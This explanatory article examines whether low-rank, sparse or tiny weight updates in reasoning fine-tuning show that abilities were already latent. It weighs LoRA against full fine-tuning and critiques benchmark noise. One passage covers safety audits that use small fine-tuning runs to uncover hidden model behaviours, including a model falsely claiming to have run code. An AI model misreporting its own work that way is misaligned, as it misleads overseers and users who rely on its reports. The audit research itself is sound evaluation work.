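# Low-rank, sparse and transferable weight updates in reasoning fine-tuning

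## What a weight update is and how its size is measured

A language model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) by passing the text so far through a long series of multiplications. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and a model usually has billions of them. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, and a weight update is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before.

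Since 2025, several research groups have found that updates that look very small can make a model much better at multi-step reasoning problems. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a compact add-on on 17,000 worked solutions and got about the same scores as when they trained every weight. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) got a large gain on school maths problems by training 13 numbers. Many researchers take these results as a sign that the model had the ability before fine-tuning. However, "small" has at least five meanings in this literature, and an update can be tiny in one sense and as large as possible in another.

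### Checkpoints and the two kinds of reasoning training

A model's weights are arranged in matrices, with several in each layer. Each matrix turns one list of numbers, 4,096 long in many mid-sized models, into another. Developers save all the matrices together as a checkpoint, most often in bfloat16 (bf16), a format that uses 16 bits per number and keeps two to three significant decimal digits. The weight update is a later checkpoint minus an earlier one, written ΔW for a single matrix W.

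The choice of the earlier checkpoint determines what a study can investigate. Pretraining on trillions of tokens produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Developers usually then train it on example conversations to produce an instruction-tuned model that answers questions, and reinforcement learning often comes last. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, treat this order as the convention and note exceptions such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model made by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. If a study starts from an instruction-tuned model, whatever it finds "already there" may have come from the instruction tuning. Starting from a base model can raise a similar problem. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses Llama-3.1-8B for its reinforcement learning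 comparisons on the maths datasets MATH and GSM because the popular Qwen models were pretrained on data that improves their maths, which makes it harder to see what later training added.

Reasoning fine-tuning comes in two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives the model a finished text y for each prompt x and raises the probability of that text, token by token. It minimises

L = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

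where π is the probability that the model assigns to token t, given the prompt and the tokens before it. In reasoning work the text is a long reasoning trace: a written solution of up to thousands of tokens, with checking, backtracking and second attempts. Li and colleagues took their traces from existing reasoning models. For one of their two sets they kept 12,000 maths and 5,000 coding solutions whose answers had passed a check. Every token of the trace is a target for the training, the wrong turns as much as the answer.

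Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) supplies no text to copy. The model samples its own answers, and a checker rewards the correct ones, for instance by comparing the final number with the right one. In GRPO, a common algorithm for this, the model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer i gets an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

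where r stands for the rewards in the group. Training then makes the tokens of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely. If all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, none of them stands out and the problem contributes nothing to the reward signal. So the method depends on the model getting there at least some of the time.

### The LoRA adapter

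Full fine-tuning lets every weight change, and its product is a second checkpoint as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper route that has since become standard. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves W frozen and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update:

W' = W + (α/r)BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096, then B is 4,096 by r and A is r by 4,096. The product BA has the same shape as W, so anyone can add it to W after training, and the merged model runs as fast as the original. B starts at zero, so the model starts out unchanged. The constant α scales the update, and dividing by r keeps the best learning rate roughly the same as r changes.

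Full fine-tuning of this matrix trains 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 numbers. At r = 16, the matrices B and A hold 65,536 numbers each, for a total of 131,072, or 0.8% of the full count. At r = 1, the total is 8,192, or 0.05%. Over all the matrices of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Thinking Machines put the rank-1 total at about 3 million. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used r = 4 on two matrices per layer and cut the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

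Hu and colleagues had reason to expect this to work. Six months earlier, in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) had tuned a language model to detect paraphrases by training only 200 numbers and using a random projection to spread them over all the weights. The model reached 90% of the score of full fine-tuning. They attributed this to pretraining, which they found lowered the number of dimensions needed for later tasks. Researchers had therefore linked small updates to pretraining before reasoning models existed.

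### Five meanings of "small"

The count just given is the number of trained parameters, which are the values the training procedure may adjust. It describes the training method and may be impossible to infer from the finished weights.

The rank of a finished update ΔW is the number of independent directions in it. An update of rank 1 is a single column times a single row. Strict rank counts even very weak directions, so researchers often use a softer version. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) uses stable rank, which is the sum of the squared strengths (singular values) of all directions, divided by the squared strength of the strongest. For example, an update with one direction of strength 10 and 4,095 directions of strength 0.01 has a rank of 4,096 but a stable rank of 1.004.

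A different quantity, update sparsity, is the share of stored weights that are the same in the checkpoints before and after the update. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two bf16 values as the same if they differ by no more than 0.00001, so their figure depends partly on that threshold.

The norm of ΔW measures how far the update moves the weights. The usual choice for a matrix is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and it is most informative when compared with the norm of W.

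The last measure is bits, and researchers use it in two ways. One is the length of the message that would let a person with the starting model rebuild the update. Thirteen numbers in bf16 take 208 bits, or 26 bytes, provided that the recipient also has the fixed recipe for spreading them over the model. The other way counts what the training run took from its data. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define excess description length (EDL) as

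EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Excess description length (EDL) is the number of bits needed to encode n training labels, each with the model as it stood just before it trained on that label, minus the number the final model would need to encode n new labels. If the first pass over 1,000 labels takes 900 bits and the trained model needs half a bit per new label, the EDL is 900 − 500 = 400 bits. A model that memorises random labels may change its weights a great deal, but its EDL stays near zero because what it memorised doesn't help it predict new labels.

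These measures can give very different results for the same update, as two simple examples show. A small multiple of the identity matrix adds the same constant to each diagonal entry and changes nothing else. It changes only one in every 4,096 entries and a single number describes it, yet it has the highest rank possible for a matrix of this shape. A column times a row has rank 1, the lowest nonzero rank, but it changes every entry if neither contains zeros. The table compares both with a rank-16 adapter and an unrestricted update, with every changed entry at size 0.01.

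| Update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix | Numbers that specify it | Bits, at 16 per number | Rank | Entries changed | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 × identity | 1 | 16 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.64 |
| One column × one row | 8,192 | 131,072 | 1 | 16,777,216 | 40.96 |
| LoRA adapter, r = 16 | 131,072 | 2,097,152 | 16 | up to 16,777,216 | up to 40.96 |
| Unrestricted | 16,777,216 | 268,435,456 | up to 4,096 | up to 16,777,216 | up to 40.96 |

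The norm can also change independently of the other two measures. Multiplying any of these updates by ten makes its norm ten times larger without changing its rank or the number of changed entries.

The same thing happens in real models. Across the reinforcement-learned checkpoints that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights had not changed. In the four models whose rank they report, the updates still had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. The 13-parameter update of Morris and colleagues is nearly the reverse. Their method multiplies the trained numbers by fixed random matrices and applies the result along the two strongest directions of each adapted matrix. Before rounding, 26 bytes of trained numbers therefore produce a rank-2 update to each matrix that slightly changes almost every entry.

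*The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (Lu, Yang et al., 2026) describes Deletion Tuning, which sets fewer than 0.05% of a model's weights to zero and changes nothing else. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, an 8-billion-parameter model tuned this way scored 83.6%, compared with 83.2% for full fine-tuning. At 1 billion parameters, the method scored six points below full fine-tuning. Measured by changed entries, this is one of the smallest updates on record. However, the method chooses the deletions by training one number for every weight in a large matrix of each layer, and the list of deletions takes up 8.4 megabytes after compression, about 300,000 times the length of the 26-byte message.

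It also matters whether an update is small because the training method limited it or because training produced a small update without any limit. Gröger and colleagues trained 18 models on simple behaviours, such as answering in a given persona, with rank-8 adapters and then with no limit on rank. The behaviour improved equally in both cases, but the updates trained without a limit had a median stable rank of 47. Rank 8 was therefore enough to learn the behaviour, but training did not produce an update of that rank unless the method required it. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, likewise found that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structure, so equal scores do not prove that the updates are equal.

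### Elicitation, teaching and the gap recovered

Elicitation is training that makes a model use an ability it already had but did not show, while teaching gives it an ability it did not have. Donoway and colleagues point out that a model scoring zero on a test may lack the ability or merely fail to use it, and that both kinds of training then raise the score.

The distinction depends on what "already had" means. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, observe that a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero, so strictly speaking it could already write anything. They propose "accessible support", the set of behaviours that a model can produce in practice on a finite budget of sampling, search and training. Training that makes a behaviour in this set more likely is elicitation, and training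 that enlarges the set is creation, their word for teaching. A correct proof that turns up once in 200 tries lies in what they call the tail of the set, and training that makes it turn up every time still counts as elicitation, even if the benchmark score rises sharply. Li and Liu accept that the boundary depends on the budget. They call accessible support a diagnostic and do not offer a unique way to measure it. They also warn that the name of the training method does not determine whether a capability was elicited or created. SFT on traces from a stronger model can add behaviour that the student would never have produced, and reinforcement learning held close to its starting point may only change how often the model produces behaviours it already had.

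Studies of small updates need a way to say how much of the benefit survives the restriction. The usual one is the gap recovered, the gain from the restricted update divided by the gain from full fine-tuning, with both gains counted from the untrained starting model. The idea goes back to the "performance gap recovered" of Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, who used it for strong models trained on a weaker model's labels and counted from the weaker model's score. In one experiment of Morris and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 40.3% on six maths benchmarks before training, 53.2% after training 196 parameters and 55.2% after full fine-tuning. The gap recovered is

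(53.2 − 40.3) / (55.2 − 40.3) = 12.9 / 14.9 = 87%

Some studies do not subtract the starting score. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) divide one final score by the other, which would turn this 87% into 96% and give the untrained model 73%. This matters little when the starting score is close to zero, as it is for some of the hidden behaviours they look for. The 90% reported by Aghajanyan and colleagues is also a share of the full fine-tuning score.

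Even with the subtraction, the measure is sensitive when the gap is narrow. On GSM8K alone, the same 196 parameters raised the model's score from 88.2% to 92.2%, while full fine-tuning reached 91.7%, so the gap recovered is 114%. The starting score can also vary. In a separate set of GSM8K runs, Morris and colleagues report a baseline of 76% for the same model. Training 13 parameters gains fifteen points over that baseline, but fewer than four over the 88.2% one. A different prompt format might explain the difference between the baselines.

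### The inference from a small update to an ability already there

Written out, the argument that many researchers draw from these results has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The update that produced the gain in reasoning was small.
2. A small update cannot carry a new ability.
3. So the ability was already in the starting model.

Papers differ in how firmly they claim that fine-tuning draws on what the base model already has. Gröger and colleagues are the most direct, concluding that "the base model already contains the capacity needed for task-specific expertise". They found that adding one vector per layer, the same for every input, matched LoRA on 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest, as one theory, that the model already stored the knowledge and only had to change the style of its answers, perhaps by making them longer. Li and colleagues write that long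 reasoning "may not rely on deep knowledge acquisition", since an adapter was enough to learn it.

Other work also supports the second premise. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model pretrained only on error-free maths solutions, which a short stage of later training could not teach to correct errors. Full fine-tuning worked only when it ran for about as long as pretraining. This result concerns short training and bears on small updates only indirectly. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes a related argument from small datasets. It reports that 1,000 examples were enough to bring out strong reasoning and infers that the pretrained weights already contained it. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* takes the same general view of all post-training. It concedes that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and suggests that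 it is often safer to assume the model encountered it in pretraining.

The word "small" appears in both premises, and the argument is valid only if it means the same thing in each. If the first premise is that an update is highly sparse, the second must also be about sparse updates, rather than about how many bits an update can hold.

The answer matters to anyone estimating what people could get a released model to do. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with the hardware can fine-tune them, but testing the model as it stands shows only what it does unprompted or with the prompts the testers thought of. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note in *The Elicitation Game* that people have brought out latent abilities in many models, sometimes long after release. Evaluators therefore also fine-tune models on the dangerous task itself, which is one of the two common elicitation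 methods described in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* Donoway and colleagues write that a latent ability may take so little data and computing power to bring out that actors with few resources can do it, and that the barrier is higher and more predictable when the ability has to be taught.

Some auditors already use this inference to test models for suspect behaviours. Kane and colleagues fine-tune a model on examples of a behaviour while letting only a small fraction of the adapter's parameters change, and treat quick learning as a sign that the model already had the behaviour. With 5% of those parameters, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 64% of its fully trained score for claiming to have run code that it had not run. It reached zero for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs. An earlier large-scale search for prompts had found the first behaviour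 in that model but not the other two. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with alternatives in a realistic audit. If small updates can also add abilities, a cheap fine-tuning run may be enough to give a model a dangerous ability it now lacks, and a search for latent abilities would not reveal that risk.

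## Adapters trained on long reasoning traces

The most direct test of whether a low-rank update is enough for reasoning is to train two copies of a model on the same traces, one through a LoRA adapter and the other with full fine-tuning. Li and colleagues did this in February 2025 with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They gave the adapter rank 64 and a learning rate ten times that of full fine-tuning, and kept the other settings the same.

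The traces came from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early open reasoning model, in sets of 7,000 and 17,000. The hardest test was AIME 2024, a US school competition with 30 problems. Before training, the model solved 16.7% of them. Full fine-tuning raised this to 33.3% with either set, while the adapter raised it to 40.0% with 7,000 traces and 33.3% with 17,000. QwQ itself scores 33.3%, so all the trained models matched or exceeded their teacher on this test. The choice of teacher mattered more than the choice of method. After full fine-tuning on 17,000 traces from the stronger DeepSeek-R1, the same model solved 56.7%.

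Three of the other tests are much larger: MATH500 (500 competition problems), OlympiadBench and the programming test LiveCodeBench. On these the adapter scored slightly lower every time, by 0.1 to 1.7 points. On AMC 2023, another school competition, with 40 problems, the two methods tied after 7,000 traces. After 17,000, the adapter scored 90.0% against 70.0%. The starting score was 67.5%, so at face value the adapter recovered 900% of the gap.

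### Sampling error on 30 and 40 problems

A score on n problems has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share solved. This is roughly how much the score would change with a different set of equally hard problems. For a model that solves a third of AIME's 30 problems, the standard error is √(0.333 × 0.667 / 30) = 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points. The difference between 40.0% and 33.3% is two problems, which is less than one standard error and therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

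Even the rise from 16.7% to 33.3% is weak evidence on its own, because it means solving ten problems instead of five. Suppose the trained model still solved the original five. If training had no real effect, each of the five changed problems would be equally likely to change in either direction, and all five would change in the same direction one time in 16. The rise to 56.7% after training on R1 traces is much stronger evidence, since it is 12 extra problems, or about 3.5 standard errors of the difference. OlympiadBench scores also rose by about nine points with the QwQ traces, so the gain from training is real.

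On AMC, the adapter solved 36 problems and full fine-tuning solved 28. The standard error of the difference is just under 9 points, so the 20-point lead is about 2.3 standard errors, which would pass the usual threshold of two if this were the only comparison. But Li and colleagues compared the two methods on five tests with two sets of traces, and in ten comparisons the probability of at least one difference this large arising by chance is about one in five. The results on the larger tests don't support an advantage for the adapter. The 900% figure is probably an accident of a small test and a narrow gap.

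The AIME scores are also weak evidence that the methods are equal. The difference between two scores near 35% has a standard error of about 12 points, so an adapter that was really ten points worse could easily tie. OlympiadBench and LiveCodeBench provide better evidence. The adapter recovered 92% and 81% of the gap on them after 17,000 traces, which is close to full fine-tuning but probably a little short of it.

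### Training on corrupted traces

Li and colleagues then tested which aspects of the traces the model was learning from. They altered 4,618 of the correct QwQ maths traces in various ways and trained the same starting model on each altered set. The last column of the table shows the average score across MATH500, AIME, AMC and OlympiadBench.

| Training traces | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average of four tests |
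|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 84.8 | 16.7 | 56.7 |
| Correct | 89.2 | 40.0 | 66.3 |
| Wrong final answers | 88.6 | 30.0 | 63.1 |
| 70% of digits random | 85.6 | 30.0 | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 5.4 | 0.0 | 2.7 |
| Without phrases such as "wait" | 86.6 | 33.3 | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 81.8 | 23.3 | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 79.2 | 13.3 | 49.5 |
| All steps swapped for steps from other traces | 77.0 | 10.0 | 44.5 |

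They conclude that the model learned the structure of long reasoning and that the content of individual steps hardly mattered. Training on traces with wrong answers lowered the score by 3.2 points, while shuffling the steps removed the entire gain. They connect this to the adapter result. Earlier work had found LoRA weak when training has to supply new knowledge, so a task on which LoRA keeps up with full fine-tuning presumably needs little of it.

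The claim about structure holds up well. The averages are noisy, because AIME and AMC make up half of each one and alone give it a standard error of about 2.8 points, but shuffling also lowered scores by 7.4 points on MATH500 and 9.4 on OlympiadBench. Length doesn't explain the loss, since the model trained on shuffled traces wrote 18,054 tokens per AIME problem, against 13,088 for the model trained on ordered ones. Over 92% of its answers opened with a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. That it wrote more and scored lower also counts against the simplest version of an idea that Morris and colleagues suggested for their 13-parameter update, that the model may only need to write more.

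The half about content is weaker, for two reasons. First, a trace with a wrong final answer is still mostly usable. *Shape of Thought* (2025) describes such traces as mixing wrong steps with many that may be correct and reusable. The wrong-answer test therefore removed the correct endings but left much of the correct mathematics in place. A sharper test would vary the steps and the answer separately. *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026) does this. Some of its training sets keep a correct trace but swap in a wrong answer, while others keep the right answer but corrupt an equation early or late in the trace, carrying the error forward where necessary.

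The other possible reason is that the correct digit is still the most common one at each position when 70% of digits are replaced. A random replacement matches the original one time in ten, so the correct digit appears about 37% of the time and each wrong digit about 7%. Next-token training pulls the model towards those frequencies, and a model that favours its most likely token will still write the correct digit. When every digit is replaced, all ten are equally common, so training no longer favours the correct one. This would explain why the average is still 62.0 at 70% and only 2.7 at 100%. If this explanation is right, the result does not show that content is unimportant.

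The starting model solved 84.8% of MATH500. Training it on 4,618 traces with meaningless numbers cut that to 5.4%, so the content of the traces destroyed an ability the model already had.

Structure and content are also hard to separate, because "structure" here largely means which claims follow from which, and that is part of the mathematics. Shuffling can put a step that uses a result before the step that derives it, so the argument may make no sense even if every sentence in the trace is true of the original problem.

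The corruption tests also concern the training data and provide little evidence about the size of the update. Li and colleagues don't state whether they used adapters or full fine-tuning for these tests.

### What the starting model could already do

Even if this reading is right, and the model learned a way of working while drawing on knowledge it already had, training could have either elicited that way of working or taught it. Before training, the model's answers to MATH500 averaged 684 tokens and contained practically none of the phrases that Li and colleagues count as signs of checking and backtracking. After training on the correct traces, they averaged 3,972 tokens and about 42 such phrases. On this evidence alone, it is just as reasonable to say that the traces taught the model to check its work.

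Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is instruction-tuned, so some of its latent abilities may come from that tuning rather than from pretraining. Li and colleagues also trained seven other models, including the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen2.5. Seven of the eight improved noticeably, so at least one of those two base models did. Instruction tuning therefore isn't always necessary for improvement, though the experiment tested the traces rather than adapters.

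Their best evidence for elicitation comes from a different experiment, which doesn't rely on any assumption about small updates. They sampled up to 128 answers per problem from the model before fine-tuning and used an oracle, a checker that knows the solution, to pick a correct one if there was any. The fine-tuned model, answering once, did about as well as the original model with 2 to 16 tries. Models that gained little from the traces also did badly with repeated tries. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, stayed below 10% on OlympiadBench with eight samples, and fine-tuning barely helped it. In Li and Liu's terms, many of the correct answers were within the original model's accessible support on a budget of 16 samples.

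However, the oracle identifies the right answer for the model. A model that produces one right answer in 16 but can't tell which one it is still lacks the ability to tell right from wrong, which is a large part of what checking and backtracking are for. Equal totals also don't prove that the two approaches solved the same problems.

### Model size

If fine-tuning on traces brings out abilities learned in pretraining, a model that learned more in pretraining should need less fine-tuning. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports that fine-tuning on 29 traces from DeepSeek-R1 recovered substantial reasoning performance in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Instruct, while the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions gained little or got worse. The smaller models still became better at predicting unseen traces, so they were evidently learning to imitate the text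 without solving more problems.

The paper uses an adapter to argue that a bigger model's advantage is not simply that it has more weights to train. A rank-1 LoRA substantially improved the 32-billion-parameter model while training about 10 million parameters, 0.03% as many as full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning of the 1.5-billion-parameter model trains roughly 150 times as many as the LoRA. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) reports that a rank-1 LoRA on the same 32-billion-parameter model recovered 73% to 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning on AIME 2024, MATH500 and the science test GPQA.

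Rank-1 adapters do much worse on a smaller model. *HyperAdapt* (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 1,000 traces from Google's Gemini. An ordinary LoRA adapter with about 1% of the model's parameters reached 63.6% on MATH500, and a method that makes a high-rank update with about a tenth as many parameters reached 64.0%. A rank-1 adapter with the same number of trained parameters as the high-rank method scored well below it, so the rank of the update itself mattered at this model size.

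So a lack of trainable capacity can't be what held the small models back in the 29-trace experiment. The large model may not have had the ability already, since larger models may also learn faster, and 29 long traces contain a lot of text. The 7-billion-parameter model failed in this experiment, but other groups have trained models of that size to reason by using far more data.

The adapter comparison in *AdaMame* (2026) fits the elicitation reading better. It used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek's traces. The adapter scored 60.6% on multilingual school maths, against 59.2% for full fine-tuning, so the model's small size did not prevent the adapter from working once earlier training had supplied the reasoning.

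### Where adapters fall behind

The earlier work that Li and colleagues had in mind includes *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), in which Biderman, Portes and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B, a model that predates long reasoning traces, on maths and code. After training on billions of tokens of mathematical web pages, a rank-256 adapter peaked at 20.3% on the school maths test GSM8K, while full fine-tuning reached 29.3%. Full fine-tuning passed the adapter's best score with no more than a quarter of the data the adapter needed to reach it.

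Training on question-and-answer pairs gave different results. With 395,000 maths pairs, a rank-256 adapter scored 63.4% and full fine-tuning scored 64.2%. With programming pairs, rank 16 reached 35.8% on the coding test HumanEval, rank 64 reached 41.7%, and rank 256 matched the 49.7% of full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues suggest that low ranks do better in maths because maths problems written in English are closer to the pretraining data.

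These earlier results weaken one step in the argument that LoRA's success shows the traces added "no new knowledge". In 2024, adapters of sufficient rank already matched full fine-tuning on example sets much larger than 17,000. A match on 17,000 traces is about what one would expect from any modest set of worked examples in a familiar domain. It may mean that the traces carried little knowledge, or only that they carried no more than a rank-64 adapter can hold.

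Adapters did less well in more recent comparisons on smaller models. In *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge*, Bondarenko, Hehn and colleagues (2026) wanted to build reasoning models that run on a phone. They trained the 3-billion and 7-billion Qwen2.5-Instruct models on 1.2 million traces, using either rank-128 adapters or full fine-tuning, and averaged AIME and AMC scores over ten runs. The table shows their results beside Li and colleagues' results for 17,000 traces. Each cell gives the score before training, with the adapter and with full fine-tuning, then the gap recovered. The two studies used different test settings, so raw scores are comparable only within a column.

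| Test | 32B, 17,000 traces, rank 64 | 7B, 1.2 million traces, rank 128 | 3B, 1.2 million traces, rank 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 16.7 / 33.3 / 33.3 (100%) | 10 / 56 / 61 (90%) | 9 / 18 / 51 (21%) |
| AMC 2023 | 67.5 / 90.0 / 70.0 (900%) | 60 / 82 / 89 (76%) | 36 / 55 / 83 (40%) |
| MATH500 | 84.8 / 86.6 / 87.8 (60%) | 76 / 93 / 95 (89%) | 66 / 79 / 92 (50%) |
| LiveCodeBench | 48.9 / 56.2 / 57.9 (81%) | 36 / 54 / 66 (60%) | 23 / 23 / 50 (0%) |

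Full fine-tuning took the 3-billion-parameter model from 9% to 51% on AIME, so the traces were good enough to teach it and it had the capacity to learn from them, yet the adapter achieved only a fifth of that gain. The adapter was also relatively large, with 7.8% as many parameters as the model, against 4.2% for the 7-billion one. Bondarenko and colleagues think that either the adapter's capacity or the training settings could be responsible. If capacity was the limit, the result is what one would expect from the elicitation argument when a model lacks an ability, since training could still add the ability but a low-rank update was too small to do so. The result would not bear on elicitation if the training settings were responsible.

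Their own search for better settings doesn't decide the question. They varied the rank from 32 to 256 on 50,000 traces and found little effect. The average over five tests moved between 38.8% and 40.2% for the 7-billion model, and between 23.8% and 24.7% for the 3-billion one. But the scores they report for the untrained models average 40% and 29% on the same five tests. The short runs had left one model where it was and made the other worse, and a training run that gains nothing can't reveal what rank the gain would need. (The 32-billion model of Li and colleagues, by contrast, improved a good deal on 7,000 traces.)

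Other 2026 results are mixed. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 350,000 traces, and no adapter of rank 64 or 256 overtook full fine-tuning, which fits a wider pattern of adapters falling behind on large trace sets. *SRPO* (2026) used on-policy distillation, in which the model gets token-by-token feedback on its own output. With this method, a rank-128 adapter reached 97.8% of full fine-tuning's AIME score of 73.3%, a shortfall of less than one problem.

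### What the adapters changed and what they lost

Shuttleworth and colleagues found that full fine-tuning and LoRA change a weight matrix's singular vectors differently. These vectors are the directions along which the matrix acts, ordered by strength. Full fine-tuning mostly kept the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix and adjusted them slightly. LoRA added strong new directions, which they call intruder dimensions, that resembled none of the old ones. In Llama-2-7B models trained on maths or code, intruder dimensions appeared at ranks up to at least 256. At rank 2,048, the adapter trained on maths had none and looked like full fine-tuning.

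In this respect, full fine-tuning stays closer to the original model than a low-rank update does, which fits poorly with the idea that low-rank updates only lightly adjust what the model already has. The new directions affected what the model forgot more than what it learned. In one maths model, shrinking the strongest intruder direction in each matrix to 30% of its size lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and undid a third of the forgetting, measured as the loss on pretraining-style text. These models learned from short solutions, and adapters trained on long traces may not behave the same way.

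Adapters are best known for causing less forgetting than full fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues trained Llama-2 on programming pairs and then tested it on general language and science questions, where it averaged 50.9% with a rank-64 adapter and 41.4% with full fine-tuning. When they trained on maths pairs, a rank-256 adapter caused almost as much forgetting as full fine-tuning.

Training on long reasoning traces preserved some of the models' other abilities and weakened others. Li and colleagues found that their 32-billion-parameter model kept most of its general knowledge and instruction-following with either an adapter or full fine-tuning. Scores on school maths in several languages fell in all six versions they tested, from 42.3% to between 30.1% and 38.7%. The adapter lost less than full fine-tuning in two of the three pairings and more in the third. In the 7-billion-parameter model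 of Bondarenko and colleagues, the HumanEval score fell from 83% to 58% with full fine-tuning and to 60% with the rank-128 adapter. They attribute the drop to the traces, which had trained the model to think at length before answering, while HumanEval requires short, direct code. An adapter can be switched off, which restores the original model exactly, and their system uses a small classifier to do this for easy questions.

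Adding traces to the training data can also make an adapter worse at its task. Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026), in *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, trained rank-32 adapters for Qwen3-8B to sort 200,000 financial headlines into 35 types of event. Adapters trained on the labels alone did better at the task than those also trained on a larger model's reasoning. General abilities stayed close to those of the original model in both cases, but one of the tests, GPQA, is too noisy to detect small losses. The original model's score on its 198 questions ranged from 48% to 57% across three runs.

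The worst loss came from one of the smallest adapters, a rank-8 adapter that *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) trained for nine epochs on a model that could already reason. The model's scores on two competitive programming tests dropped substantially and ended significantly below those of the fully fine-tuned model. Even a low-rank update can be large enough to damage abilities the model learned in earlier training.

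## Adapters trained by reinforcement learning

Imitating a long trace means learning to predict thousands of tokens. In RLVR, the model learns only from whether each of its own answers was right, which is about one bit per answer, so an adapter may need much less capacity. Researchers have tested this with smaller and smaller adapters: rank 32 in April 2025, rank 1 that September and 13 trained parameters in February 2026. All three studies report that the restricted update came close to full fine-tuning. The size of the gain is less certain, because the headline figures of the first and third depend on the choice of checkpoint or starting score.

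### Tina

In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) added rank-32 adapters to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had already trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. They trained the adapters with GRPO on two GPUs, sampling four answers per problem, and estimated their costs from the commercial cloud price of about $1 an hour per GPU. Their training data came from five public recipes. Other groups had already used each recipe to train every weight of the same starting model, so each adapter has a fully trained counterpart.

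The starting model averaged 41.2% on six tests: AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023, MATH500, GPQA and Minerva (272 university-level problems). The best adapter averaged 50.6% and raised the AIME 2024 score from 23.3% to 43.3%. Reaching the best checkpoint cost $8, and testing it cost another $1. All the experiments together cost $526.

However, Wang and colleagues chose the $9 checkpoint because it had the highest average score on the same six tests used to evaluate it. They tested 17 checkpoints from that run, 50 training steps apart. The average was 50.6% at step 450, 43.1% at step 500 and 48.5% at step 550. A model is unlikely to lose that much ability in 50 steps and regain most of it in the next 50. Three of the six tests have only 30 or 40 problems, which gives the average a standard error of about 2.4 points. The 17 averages have a standard deviation of 1.9 points, so sampling noise could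 explain most of the variation, and the chosen checkpoint may have scored highest mostly by luck.

The table compares each fully trained model with the best Tina checkpoint and with the mean of all Tina checkpoints from the same recipe.

| Recipe | Full fine-tuning | Tina, best checkpoint | Tina, mean of all checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| STILL-3 | 44.9 | 48.2 | 45.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 48.7 | 48.4 | 42.5 |
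| Open-RS1 | 44.5 | 48.6 | 45.3 |
| Open-RS2 | 41.6 | 50.6 | 46.0 |
| Open-RS3 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 45.8 |
| Mean | 45.1 | 49.0 | 44.9 |

The adapters beat full fine-tuning by four points when compared by best checkpoint, but the two are level when compared by mean. The mean slightly understates the adapters' performance because it includes early checkpoints and one run that fell to 34.5% halfway through and only partly recovered. Even so, it is safer to describe the adapters as about as good as full fine-tuning than as better. The average gain over the starting model in the best run was 4.8 points rather than 9.4.

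Rank made no detectable difference. With 1,390 training problems, adapters of rank 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 all had best scores between 47% and 49%.

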